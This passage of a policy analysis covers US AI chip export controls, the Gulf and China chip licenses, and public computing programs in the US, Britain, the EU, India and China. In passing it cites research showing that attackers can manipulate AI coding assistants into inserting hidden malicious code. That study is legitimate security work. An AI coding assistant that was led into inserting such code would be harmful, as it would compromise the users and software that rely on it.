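By mid-May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) had received 67 public comments on the framework. On May 13, before the comment period ended and two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it had told its officials not to enforce the framework and would replace it later. BIS called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it would have burdened companies and demoted dozens of countries to second-tier status.

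BIS did not then repeal the rule. The framework stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, so its license requirements remained law even though BIS had promised not to enforce them. BIS also published two versions of the announcement. In one it wrote that it had "announced" a rescission, and in the other that it had "initiated" one.

This somewhat weakened the older chip ban, because it left the license requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries unclear until BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips were shipped through this gap. The administration, which considered the framework too burdensome, had made the controls on China less clear for a year, probably without meaning to.

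In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, the congressional auditor, whether the announcement was itself a rule. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and gives Congress a quick procedure for rejecting them. The Commerce Department had sent Congress nothing because it considered the announcement only a press release.

GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision of May 12, agreed with the department that the planned repeal was not yet a rule, because the department had taken none of the steps needed to carry it out. GAO rejected the department's argument that its refusal to enforce the framework was not final either. The department had relied on a test that courts use to decide whether a company may sue an agency, and GAO answered that this test has no bearing on Congress's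 power to review rules. GAO also found that the non-enforcement policy was not provisional, since the department had not asked for comments on it or described any further step.

The department also argued that it had only decided how to use its enforcement officers, as agencies do all the time. It cited an earlier GAO decision that a Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who crossed the border illegally was not subject to the act. GAO distinguished that case because the border policy had not changed migrants' legal duties, whereas the chip announcement had in effect suspended a whole set of licensing and reporting duties for every exporter. GAO also cited the department's own statement that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", an effect that makes the policy hard to describe as an internal matter.

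GAO's reasoning is persuasive, and it matters beyond chips. If an agency could cancel any rule by promising not to enforce it, it would never need to follow the procedure for repealing one. But GAO cannot order an agency to enforce anything. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the framework was still legally in effect and that no valid action excused companies from complying. This was awkward for exporters who had relied on the announcement for a year.

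Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 18. Under Senate practice, printing it starts the period in which Congress can use the fast-track procedure to reject a rule an agency never submitted. But a resolution to reject the non-enforcement policy would have needed President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, so it had almost no chance of succeeding.

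BIS formally repealed most of the framework on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access. Gayed lists the removed provisions, including the worldwide license requirement, the country caps, the exceptions for allies and small orders, the terms for validated data centers and the control on model weights. Gayed describes the repeal as complete, but Morrison Foerster notes that two parts survived. One lets private companies send controlled chips without a license to factories and warehouses outside the embargoed countries while the chips are being made or stored. The other applies the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips worldwide. BIS also restored the 2023 license requirement for countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam.

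The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in the repeal that the framework "has never been enforced". That is true of the license requirements, but BIS had begun to apply the quotas in a small way. It counted licensed chips from January 13, 2025, and published each country's total on a dashboard, which it last updated on February 10, three weeks after the change of president.

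## Negotiated licenses and country deals after the tiers

BIS stopped updating its public count of licensed chips in February 2025, but companies kept applying for licenses to ship chips to the Gulf and to China. The Trump administration settled quantities with one government or company at a time, in exchange for investment, security promises or a share of the revenue, rather than announcing a new quota for each country.

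### The Gulf agreements

President Trump announced agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) on a tour of the region in May 2025, the same week that BIS dropped the diffusion framework. In Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments agreed on a data center campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. The Emirati AI company G42 would build it, and American companies would use most of it. Reuters reported a preliminary plan to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In Riyadh, Nvidia agreed to supply "several hundred thousand" chips over five years to Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund.

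The UAE promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it built at home. It also promised to bring its security rules closer to Washington's and to prevent diversion. Saudi Arabia raised its general pledge of investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion in November 2025 but did not tie the money to a number of chips.

The licenses covered fewer chips than promised and took months to issue. Microsoft said it received licenses in September 2025 to ship Nvidia GB300s to its UAE data centers, equivalent to 60,400 of the much older A100s. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if they met security and reporting requirements. G42's allowance was about a third of its annual share under the preliminary plan.

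Nvidia's published 4-bit speed, without sparsity, gives each GB300 processor a TPP of about 60,000. The license for G42 therefore came to

35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion TPP,

or about 133,000 H100s. That is more than two and a half times what all the ordinary buyers in the UAE could have licensed under the framework, though an approved operator could eventually have had more. Microsoft's licenses come to only about 19,000 H100s, if it measured equivalence in the same way. The number for G42 could also be twice as high, because Nvidia uses the name GB300 for a module with two processors. A quota in TPP would have left no such doubt.

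Deliveries are harder to trace than licenses. Microsoft said in late 2025 that it had already accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under licenses from the Biden administration. Neither the U.S. government nor the Gulf governments appear to have published a count of deliveries to G42 or Humain. In July 2026 BIS issued a rule that gave the UAE more favorable treatment under the export regulations, according to Miller & Chevalier.

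### Fifteen percent of the H20

The first deal over China concerned Nvidia's H20 chip, which the administration had restricted in April 2025. In July Nvidia said that officials had assured it that licenses would be granted. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. President Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent.

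The payment was legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars BIS from charging a fee for considering a license application. Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation setting out the arrangement.

The question became less important after Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and officials discouraged companies from buying it. In September the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying another chip Nvidia had designed for them. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and the U.S. government's share would have been $7.5 million.

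### The January 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25 percent. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Its TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20, so allowing its sale was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20.

BIS issued a rule implementing the decision on January 15, 2026, effective that day and without prior public comment. The upper limits for case-by-case review seem to be based on AMD's MI325X, which BIS names alongside the H200 as an example. AMD's published speeds give the MI325X a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit of 21,000. More powerful chips stayed under a presumption of denial, as did the H200 if the buyer was a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad.

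Several conditions put American customers first. An applicant must show that its exports will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. Exports of a chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, also may not exceed half the amount American customers have received since the chip's launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The limit rises only while Americans keep buying the chip, and they may soon stop once newer ones are available.

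An independent laboratory must test every shipment. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security lets the laboratory choose a sample from each batch and check its TPP, memory and link speed. This guards against exporters shipping faster chips than they declared, but does not affect where the chips go afterward.

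For that, BIS relies on the buyer's customer checks. The buyer must describe how it screens customers and secures its building, and must keep military and weapons users from accessing the chips remotely. A cloud company must also promise not to transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license application, unless BIS agrees. The exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, or whose parent companies are. BIS could use the list to learn who rents American chips inside China, which it could not have learned through any earlier measure. But the buyer supplies the list, and officials in Washington would find it hard to verify.

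The testing requirement also helped the government collect its 25 percent. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to America first. The government charges a 25 percent tariff when they arrive, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The administration may have chosen this route because an import tariff at least looks different from an export tax, which the Constitution forbids.

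### Approved in Washington, held up in Beijing

The public learned the size of the program on November 19, 2026, when Representative Brian Mast released license records that BIS had given his committee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the history of the export control law. By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs across 21 applications. Their combined computing power exceeds Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025. To export all the approved chips within the 50 percent limit, Nvidia and AMD would have had to sell about 1.76 million of the same chips in the United States.

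A report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı*, gives the license requests and approvals for four companies.

| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 948,950 | 75,000 | 8 percent |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | 100 percent |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | 100 percent |
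| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100 percent |
| All buyers | More than 3.4 million | 879,868 | About 26 percent |

All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), Chris McGuire called it "astonishing" that such companies received over 30 percent of the chips, and doubted that the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the licenses. He described the chips as "sent to China", but the four companies' 31 percent share is of approvals, and most of the chips had probably not arrived. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the Pentagon added some buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses. The January rule excludes military users under BIS's own definition, which is separate from the Pentagon's list, so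 the approvals did not necessarily break the rule. But they suggest that the Commerce Department and the Pentagon disagreed about which Chinese companies were dangerous.

The committee, whose chairman wants stricter controls, also accused Nvidia of asking to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales. The customer checks were supposed to catch such fronts.

Deliveries lagged far behind approvals because Beijing had its own controls. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told its agents not to let H200s in, and that officials had told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

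Beijing relented slightly in August and began issuing import licenses case by case, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that Hong Kong, where the chips were supposed to stay, cannot supply enough electricity to run them.

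By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion in licensed sales of the H200's chip family to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Either the sources overstated the stockpile or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of it as sold.

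On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this kind to China. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether shipments would resume. The program therefore delivered at least tens of thousands of chips to China in its first year, out of almost 880,000 approved. The Chinese government seems to have limited sales more than the U.S. government did.

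### The withdrawn global rule and the export packages

The administration tried to write a general rule. On February 26, 2026, the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" for review. The draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

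The draft sorted buyers by the size of their order, whereas the diffusion framework had sorted them mainly by country. Press accounts described a simple review for orders of up to about 1,000 chips and closer scrutiny for larger clusters. Freifeld reported for Reuters that, for 200,000 chips or more, the department considered requiring the buyer's country to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees. This would have made the UAE bargain a general policy and shown other governments roughly what they would have to offer.

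The department withdrew the draft on March 13, after 15 days, without giving a reason. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to combine AI dominance with national security. The department had promised that its rule would not resemble President Biden's "burdensome" framework, but people who knew the draft thought it was also quite burdensome. When BIS repealed the framework in November 2026, it added license requirements for particular countries but no size tiers.

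In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program to sell more American AI abroad. Groups of companies would propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for particular countries. Officials would choose among the proposals and support the winners with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The AI Action Plan, published the same month, offered such exports to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance".

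The program allocates chips by promoting selected export packages. It sets no quota for any country, so buyers can't use it to find out how many chips they can have. A chosen group must still comply with export controls, so its package can win federal support and then wait for a chip license.

### A rule against subsidiaries, put on hold

Negotiations with China also affected an enforcement measure. The Entity List had restricted only the organizations it named, so a listed Chinese company could set up a subsidiary under another name and keep buying. On September 30, 2025, BIS published the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed organizations. The rule added their stakes together, so a company was restricted if two listed companies each held 25 percent of it.

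After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025, six weeks after it took effect, and China suspended new export controls on rare earths. In *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), BIS estimated that exporters would file 245 fewer license applications as a result, and set the rule to return automatically on November 10, 2026.

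One day before the suspension of the affiliates rule was due to expire, BIS extended it through January 10, 2027, in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China in turn extended the suspension of its own controls on 16 American organizations by two months, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) links to the latest round of trade talks. As of December 2026, the affiliates rule remains suspended, and it will take effect again in January unless BIS renews the suspension.

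The pause matters less for advanced AI chips than for older chips and ordinary parts. A Chinese company's subsidiary already needs a license for advanced AI chips wherever it is, while an unlisted subsidiary can often buy the other goods freely. BIS also added no organizations to the Entity List in the first half of 2026, after adding 143 in 2025. Miller & Chevalier cite staff turnover and a long government shutdown as causes of the agency's general inactivity, so the trade talks may not be the only cause.

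### Whether bargaining worked better than a formula

Bargaining was slow, even though two parties can settle terms without drafting hundreds of pages of rules for everyone else. G42 waited six months for its first license after the Abu Dhabi announcement, and the first substantial H200 deliveries came about eight months after President Trump approved the sales. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Nvidia, defending its H200 shipments as legal and authorized, said review and licensing had taken more than half a year. Yet The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that, according to three people, Kessler had pressed staff to approve the sales faster. Both accounts can be true if officials spent months on the terms and then hurried the individual reviews. Under the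 framework, some companies were to receive a decision within 30 days, but BIS never had to meet that deadline.

Predictability suffered more. Within 20 months, Nvidia lost permission to sell the H20, regained it in exchange for a share of the revenue, got permission to sell a much better chip for a larger share, and stopped shipping that one too. A company planning a data center needs to know years ahead how many chips it can get. The framework would have provided those numbers, at least up to 2027, if the next administration had kept it.

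Defenders of the negotiated approach can point to the Emirati promise to match its data centers with American ones, which no formula would have produced. They can also note that no European government was told it belonged to a second tier. Officials could adjust the terms as chips aged and use them in talks about rare earths. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of China on November 20, 2026, that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", ABC News reported, and the newest chips do remain off limits there. The investment promises are less credible, because the governments that made them can delay the spending once they have the chips.

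The strongest objection concerns equal treatment. Tencent received everything it asked for and Alibaba received 8 percent of its request, but BIS published no reasons. It may have had good ones, since Alibaba asked for more than six times as many chips as Tencent and BIS may have wanted to prevent any one company from building a very large cluster. But rivals and courts cannot test unpublished reasons. By contrast, everyone could see that the framework's equal treatment of countries was crude, because it gave India and Malta the same cap.

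A BIS spokesperson responded to criticism of the H200 licenses by citing the department's "long track record of transparency with Congress". The January rule is public, including the laboratory tests, and is far more detailed than anything published about the Gulf licenses. But it specifies only who may apply for a license, not who will receive one. The public saw the licensing results only because a committee chairman used a legal power to release them, six months after the last approval in the records.

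## Public computing programs

Governments can change who has compute by paying for it, as well as by licensing chip exports. From 2024 the United States, Britain, the European Union and India offered free or subsidized computing time to researchers and smaller companies. China also subsidizes smaller companies and is linking data centers across the country so that work can move to wherever chips are idle.

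### Four programs that pay for computing time

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House science office launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 as a two-year pilot. It combines time on existing federal supercomputers with donations from companies. According to NSF, Nvidia offered $30 million in support and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. NSF also announced a gift of one million H100 hours from the cloud company Voltage Park, enough to run about 114 chips for a year.

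NSF is now turning the pilot into a permanent program (GovExec, 2026). A new operations center in San Diego will receive $35 million over five years for a portal, training and coordination, but not for chips (Bruch, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*, 2026). That is $7 million a year, or about 1 percent of the $655 million for AI in NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026).

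The National Science Foundation (NSF) counts more than 800 research projects supported by the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot since 2024. NSF leads the allocation of the pilot's computing time, and the rules have varied by machine. To use Summit, the largest supercomputer in the pilot, researchers had to propose work that needed at least a fifth of the machine, according to *The NAIRR Pilot*, an assessment by Georgetown University's CSET.

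The British government built new machines for its AI Research Resource. The larger one, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,444 H100s. It and a smaller machine in Cambridge made up a first phase costing £300 million, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). The government has also committed £1 billion to expand the country's capacity twentyfold in five years.

Projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. According to Startup Mag, assessors on one of the application routes judge, among other things, whether a project could advance AI, whether it needs the chips it requests and whether it raises ethical problems. The best proposals get computing time first, and a partly random draw can decide among the middling ones until the hours run out. The public research funder UKRI and the science department make the final decisions.

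The UK government's *AI open access call* offers up to 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI (a GPU hour is one processor running for one hour). Each project can receive between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours. At the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier, 1.4 million GPU hours on H100s would provide about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a fiftieth of the general threshold in the 2023 US order.

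In the European Union, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking runs the AI Factories, which combine supercomputers with technical help for companies. Its board consists of the European Commission, 38 participating states and three private members (Axner, 2026, *AI Factories Update*). Pelegrin (2026) puts total investment at around €10 billion for 2021 to 2027, though this includes supercomputers for other kinds of science. The largest AI Factories should eventually have about 25,000 advanced AI processors each.

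EuroHPC charges nothing for access and gives priority to startups and smaller companies. Under EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, a company can get up to 50,000 GPU hours over three months, enough to run about 23 GPUs continuously. EuroHPC takes these applications in the order they arrive and approves them within four working days. Companies that need more apply for a separate large-scale award, and researchers in EU-funded programs go through peer review, according to IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers* (2025).

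India's government subsidizes time on chips that private cloud companies own. A division of the Digital India Corporation runs the IndiaAI Mission, whose budget is about 10,372 crore rupees, according to the OECD. The budget was worth about $1.25 billion when the cabinet approved it in March 2024. It covers compute, training, startups and other work. By March 2026 the mission had enrolled 38,231 GPUs at about 65 rupees (70 cents) an hour, according to New Kerala's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026).

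By June 2025, the cloud companies had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs approved by then, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups Building Foundational AI* reports that the government pays the whole computing bill for startups that build foundation models and 40 percent for other uses. Government bodies have 78 of the 190 approved projects, and startups and small businesses have 46, although officials usually describe the program as help for startups and universities.

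California may add its own public cluster. SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, provides for a consortium to design a public cloud called CalCompute, preferably at the University of California. The consortium's plan is due by January 1, 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

### China's network and its compute vouchers

Officials learn a good deal about the projects these programs support but very little about anyone else's computing. British officials can track and audit each project's use of the public machines through an online portal (Alam, 2026). European users must file a report when their computing time runs out. Indian officials learn somewhat more because they review with the cloud companies how many GPUs are running and who gets time on them, but the reviews cover only chips in the program. A company that donates computing time to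 NAIRR doesn't have to disclose how many chips it has left.

China's program is much broader. At the end of March 2026 the country had 1.88 million petaflops of AI computing capacity at 16-bit precision, and a national monitoring and dispatch platform had connected 1.37 million of them, according to CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster. In H100s, the connected part is

1.37 × 10<sup>21</sup> ÷ (9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 1.39 million,

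and the national total is about 1.9 million. That total is close to the two million or so implied by Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing power, although official statistics may not count the same chips.

*First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) reports that the platform works through regional platforms, the first ten of which joined in August 2025. A dispatcher is supposed to send each job to a data center based on the job's urgency, budget and chip requirements. A Chinese standards official told China Daily (2026) that large training runs have low priority because, unlike remote surgery, they can wait.

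Some of this capacity belongs to neither the central government nor a public laboratory. In Hubei province, the telecom company Hubei Mobile is bringing other owners' idle machines under unified management, according to the Digital China Summit (2026). It is unclear how much of the connected capacity is private, whether owners have to join and whether a dispatcher can make them accept a job. National standards for the network, including guidelines for the monitoring and dispatch platform, are also unfinished. China began work on them only in January 2026, according to SESEC's *China’s National Integrated Computing Network Framework Takes Shape with Draft Standards*.

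Under the sorting test, the network mainly serves allocation, because its purpose is to match work with idle chips. To do that, a dispatcher needs to know where chips are, what type they are and whether they are in use. Officials in Beijing may therefore have a more complete record of the country's AI hardware than American or European officials have of theirs. The record need not include what a customer trains, because a dispatcher can place a job without knowing what model it will produce.

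Chinese city governments give smaller companies vouchers that cover up to 80 percent of the cost of renting AI computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies*. These cities include Beijing, Shenzhen and Chengdu. Shanghai allocates 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) a year to vouchers, according to GMT8 Press' *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026). China Daily's *China explores token banks for SMEs, aiming for low-cost computing access* (2026) reports that a national plan from April 2026 would distribute vouchers through existing service platforms for small businesses and encourages cities to make them easier to redeem.

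### Public capacity and one private data center

CSET estimated that the American pilot had a capacity of 3.77 exaflops (3.77 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second) in early 2024. It equated this with roughly 5,000 H100s, but at 989 trillion operations per second each, it would take about 3,800. By comparison, the large private US data centers that Epoch AI tracks average about 190,000 H100-equivalents each.

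| Public computing | Date | H100-equivalents | Share of an average large private site |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's first six federal resources | 2024 | 3,800 | 2 percent |
| Isambard-AI | 2025 | 5,444 | 3 percent |
| IndiaAI Mission, if every chip matched an H100 | 2026 | 38,231 | 20 percent |
| One of the largest AI Factories, on the same assumption | Planned | 25,000 | 13 percent |

Isambard-AI, all of India's enrolled chips and one of the largest AI Factories would together have about 69,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a third of one private site. This estimate probably overstates India's capacity, because its total includes slower chips, and understates Europe's, because it may install faster ones. China's figure of 1.39 million is not comparable because it includes commercial data centers as well as public ones, and the state did not pay for all of them.

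Even these numbers overstate the American pilot's resources. Summit, which provided 87.5 percent of the pilot's original capacity, was due to retire in October 2024. The other machines were equivalent to about 480 H100s, though donors and newer federal machines have since added more. CSET also calculated that the pilot had allocated 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to AI projects. That total, spread over many projects, is about a thirtieth of the 2023 order's reporting threshold for a single model.

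Public programs would have to grow very fast just to keep their present share of computing capacity. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* found that capacity was growing by about 18 percent a year at American universities, 43 percent at national facilities and 78 percent in industry. At that rate, industry's capacity would grow about eighteenfold in five years, only slightly less than the twentyfold increase Britain plans.

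### Whether the programs are too small to matter

Critics can fairly say that none of the four programs will change who builds the most capable models. No applicant can get enough computing time for a frontier training run, and the companies at the frontier do not need public computing time. Governments have spent far too little on these programs to produce a public rival to OpenAI or Google.

NAIRR's stated goals include AI-assisted science, training students, and making AI more secure and easier to interpret. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes work that fits these goals. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. Researchers at Cornell tested how well models untie knots in a simulated rope and found that performance fell as the knots became more complex. Neither project needed a frontier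 cluster, but a university department might have struggled to pay for the chips.

Sastry and colleagues also argue that academic access matters because professors leave for industry partly to get more compute, leaving fewer people to train graduate students or check companies' claims about their models. A few hundred chips can help with that, but outsiders who want to study the newest closed models also need access to the models, and NAIRR gets some of that access from the developers. OpenAI, for example, offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety and social effects. Companies can stop donating access, which makes it an awkward basis for independent scrutiny.

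India has the best case for national capacity. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reports that companies in India's program have released models for Indian languages, some of which beat leading frontier models on regional benchmarks. Developers with a narrower goal can apparently do useful work with much less compute. But startup executives and researchers told Business Standard (2026) that cheap computing alone was unlikely to close India's gap in AI. India still depends on foreign chips, and its 38,231 GPUs would have used up much of its quota under the diffusion framework.

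Governments also have to choose between building machines and paying for time on private ones. Sastry and colleagues point out that cloud credits are quicker to arrange but can strengthen the largest cloud companies. India has reduced this problem by enrolling 14 providers. Britain and the EU own more of the machines they offer, so a supplier cannot easily withdraw them, but they have to replace the chips as they age.

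Even small awards can carry risk. Sastry and colleagues warn that subsidized users need oversight, since poorly supervised public funding has paid for dangerous research in other fields. On H100s at 40 percent utilization, Europe's 50,000-hour award comes to about 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, just under the 2023 order's threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for biological models. By the same calculation, Britain's largest award is about twenty times that threshold. The British assessors already consider ethics before they award computing time. Europe's four-day, first-come route leaves much less time to notice a worrying project.

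## Which functions were built, and why enforcement went furthest

The table below sorts the measures, including the public programs, by main function and adds their closest successors from 2026. Visibility counts as a secondary function only if a measure requires more information than an ordinary license application does. "Applied" means that a company has filed a report, lost a sale or paid a fine, or that someone has received computing time. The table omits voluntary reporting schemes and proposals that would only improve policing, such as whistleblower rewards.

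| Measure | Main function | Secondary function | Furthest stage | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip bans, 2022 and 2023 | Enforcement | Visibility | Applied | In force, with case-by-case review for some chips |
| US controls on chipmaking tools, services and memory, 2022 to 2024 | Enforcement | None | Applied | In force |
| Dutch and Japanese tool controls, 2023 | Enforcement | None | In force | In force |
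| Foundry due diligence rule, January 2025 | Enforcement | Visibility | In force | In force, stricter since November 2026 |
| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | Enforcement | None | In force | Suspended through January 10, 2027 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Enforcement | None | Passed by the House | Not law |
| License for data centers serving Chinese companies, November 2026 | Enforcement | None | In force | In force |
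| Approval of data center operators, October 2024 | Allocation | Visibility | In force | Framework's terms for it repealed |
| Diffusion framework, January 2025 | Allocation | Visibility, enforcement | In force, never enforced | Mostly repealed |
| Gulf chip licenses, 2025 | Allocation | Visibility | Applied | In effect |
| H20 and H200 licenses for China, 2025 and 2026 | Allocation | Visibility | Applied | H200 rule in force, Nvidia's shipments stopped |
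| American AI Exports Program, July 2025 | Allocation | None | In force | In force |
| Draft global permit rule, February 2026 | Allocation | Not known | Unpublished draft | Withdrawn |
| Licenses for five more countries, November 2026 | Allocation | Visibility | In force | In force |
| Public computing in the US, Britain, the EU and India | Allocation | Visibility | Applied | Running |
| China's computing network and vouchers | Allocation | Visibility | Applied | Growing |
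| US survey of AI developers, January 2024 | Visibility | None | Applied | Finished |
| US cloud customer checks, January 2024 | Visibility | Enforcement | Proposed | Not final |
| US quarterly reports on training and clusters, September 2024 | Visibility | None | Proposed | Probably dormant |
| Chip Security Act, May 2025 | Visibility | None | Passed by a House committee | Not law, but may join the defense bill |
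| EU AI Act duties on large models | Visibility | Enforcement | Applied | In force |
| EU energy reports from data centers | Visibility | None | Applied | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Visibility | None | In force | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Visibility | None | Signed | Duties begin January 2027 |

BIS adopted four enforcement measures between 2022 and 2025. All four took legal effect, and three still apply. Of the four federal visibility measures, one was a one-time survey, two were proposed but never adopted, and one is still a bill, so no federal law currently requires regular reports on AI training or large clusters. Most federal allocation measures took effect, but the most ambitious, the diffusion framework, remained in the regulations for 22 months without limiting any sales.

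Among other governments, the European Union, California and New York required reporting by law, while Britain, India and China mainly spent money on computing power. Only the Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in denying equipment to China.

Almost all of the enforcement in the table consists of denying compute to a rival state. Hardly any government uses compute to make AI developers obey rules about AI. The diffusion framework would have let BIS cut off a data center operator that permitted forbidden uses, but nobody enforced those terms. The nearest surviving example is the H200 rule of January 2026, which requires Chinese buyers to prevent military users from accessing the chips.

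### Moving the export bans to allocation

This pattern depends partly on how the measures are classified. Sastry and colleagues treated export bans mainly as allocation. Under their classification, all seven enforcement measures in the table would count as allocation, which would then be the main function of 16 of the 24 measures. Enforcement would be the main function of none, so it would be the least developed of the three functions instead of the one that went furthest.

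One compromise would keep measures against named organizations under enforcement and move those against whole countries out of it. The affiliates rule and BIS's additions to the Entity List would then stay under enforcement, but most of the chip and equipment bans would still move.

The visibility measures stay in the same category under any of these schemes, so the finding that holds under all of them is that the US government did far more to control who may have advanced chips than to find out what people do with them.

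### Counting the information that licensing yields

Licensing also produces information, so a fair comparison has to include it. Nine of the 16 measures that mainly serve enforcement or allocation require information beyond what an ordinary license application contains.

The H200 rule requires the most detail about users because it calls for lists of remote users. The text in the Federal Register also ties sales to China to US sales, so an exporter must count its US sales of the chip, which could give BIS a rare figure on the domestic market.

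Shorter licenses can have a similar effect. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) reports that Samsung and SK Hynix lost their standing permission to bring American chipmaking tools into their Chinese factories and received annual licenses instead. BIS can now review these factories every year, although it probably made the change more for control than for information.

Sorting this information by subject shows where the gaps are.

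| Subject | What federal officials can use | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign buyers of chips | License applications, shipment filings, reports on American buyers in five countries | Details of many buyers who need no license |
| Where exported chips are now | Inspections and companies' own audits | Routine location checks |
| Who rents chips | License applications from data centers serving Chinese companies, lists of remote H200 users | Most other foreign customers, and anyone renting in the United States |
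| Large clusters in the United States | Company statements, permits and satellite images | A duty to report |
| Large training runs | Voluntary access to finished models, disclosures under state law | A federal duty to report |

Export licensing mainly provides information about chips that leave the country. But in May 2025, about three quarters of the computing power in the large clusters that Epoch AI tracked was in the United States, where buyers need no export license. Counting license information therefore makes the government look much better informed about foreign buyers, but hardly more so about domestic AI developers.

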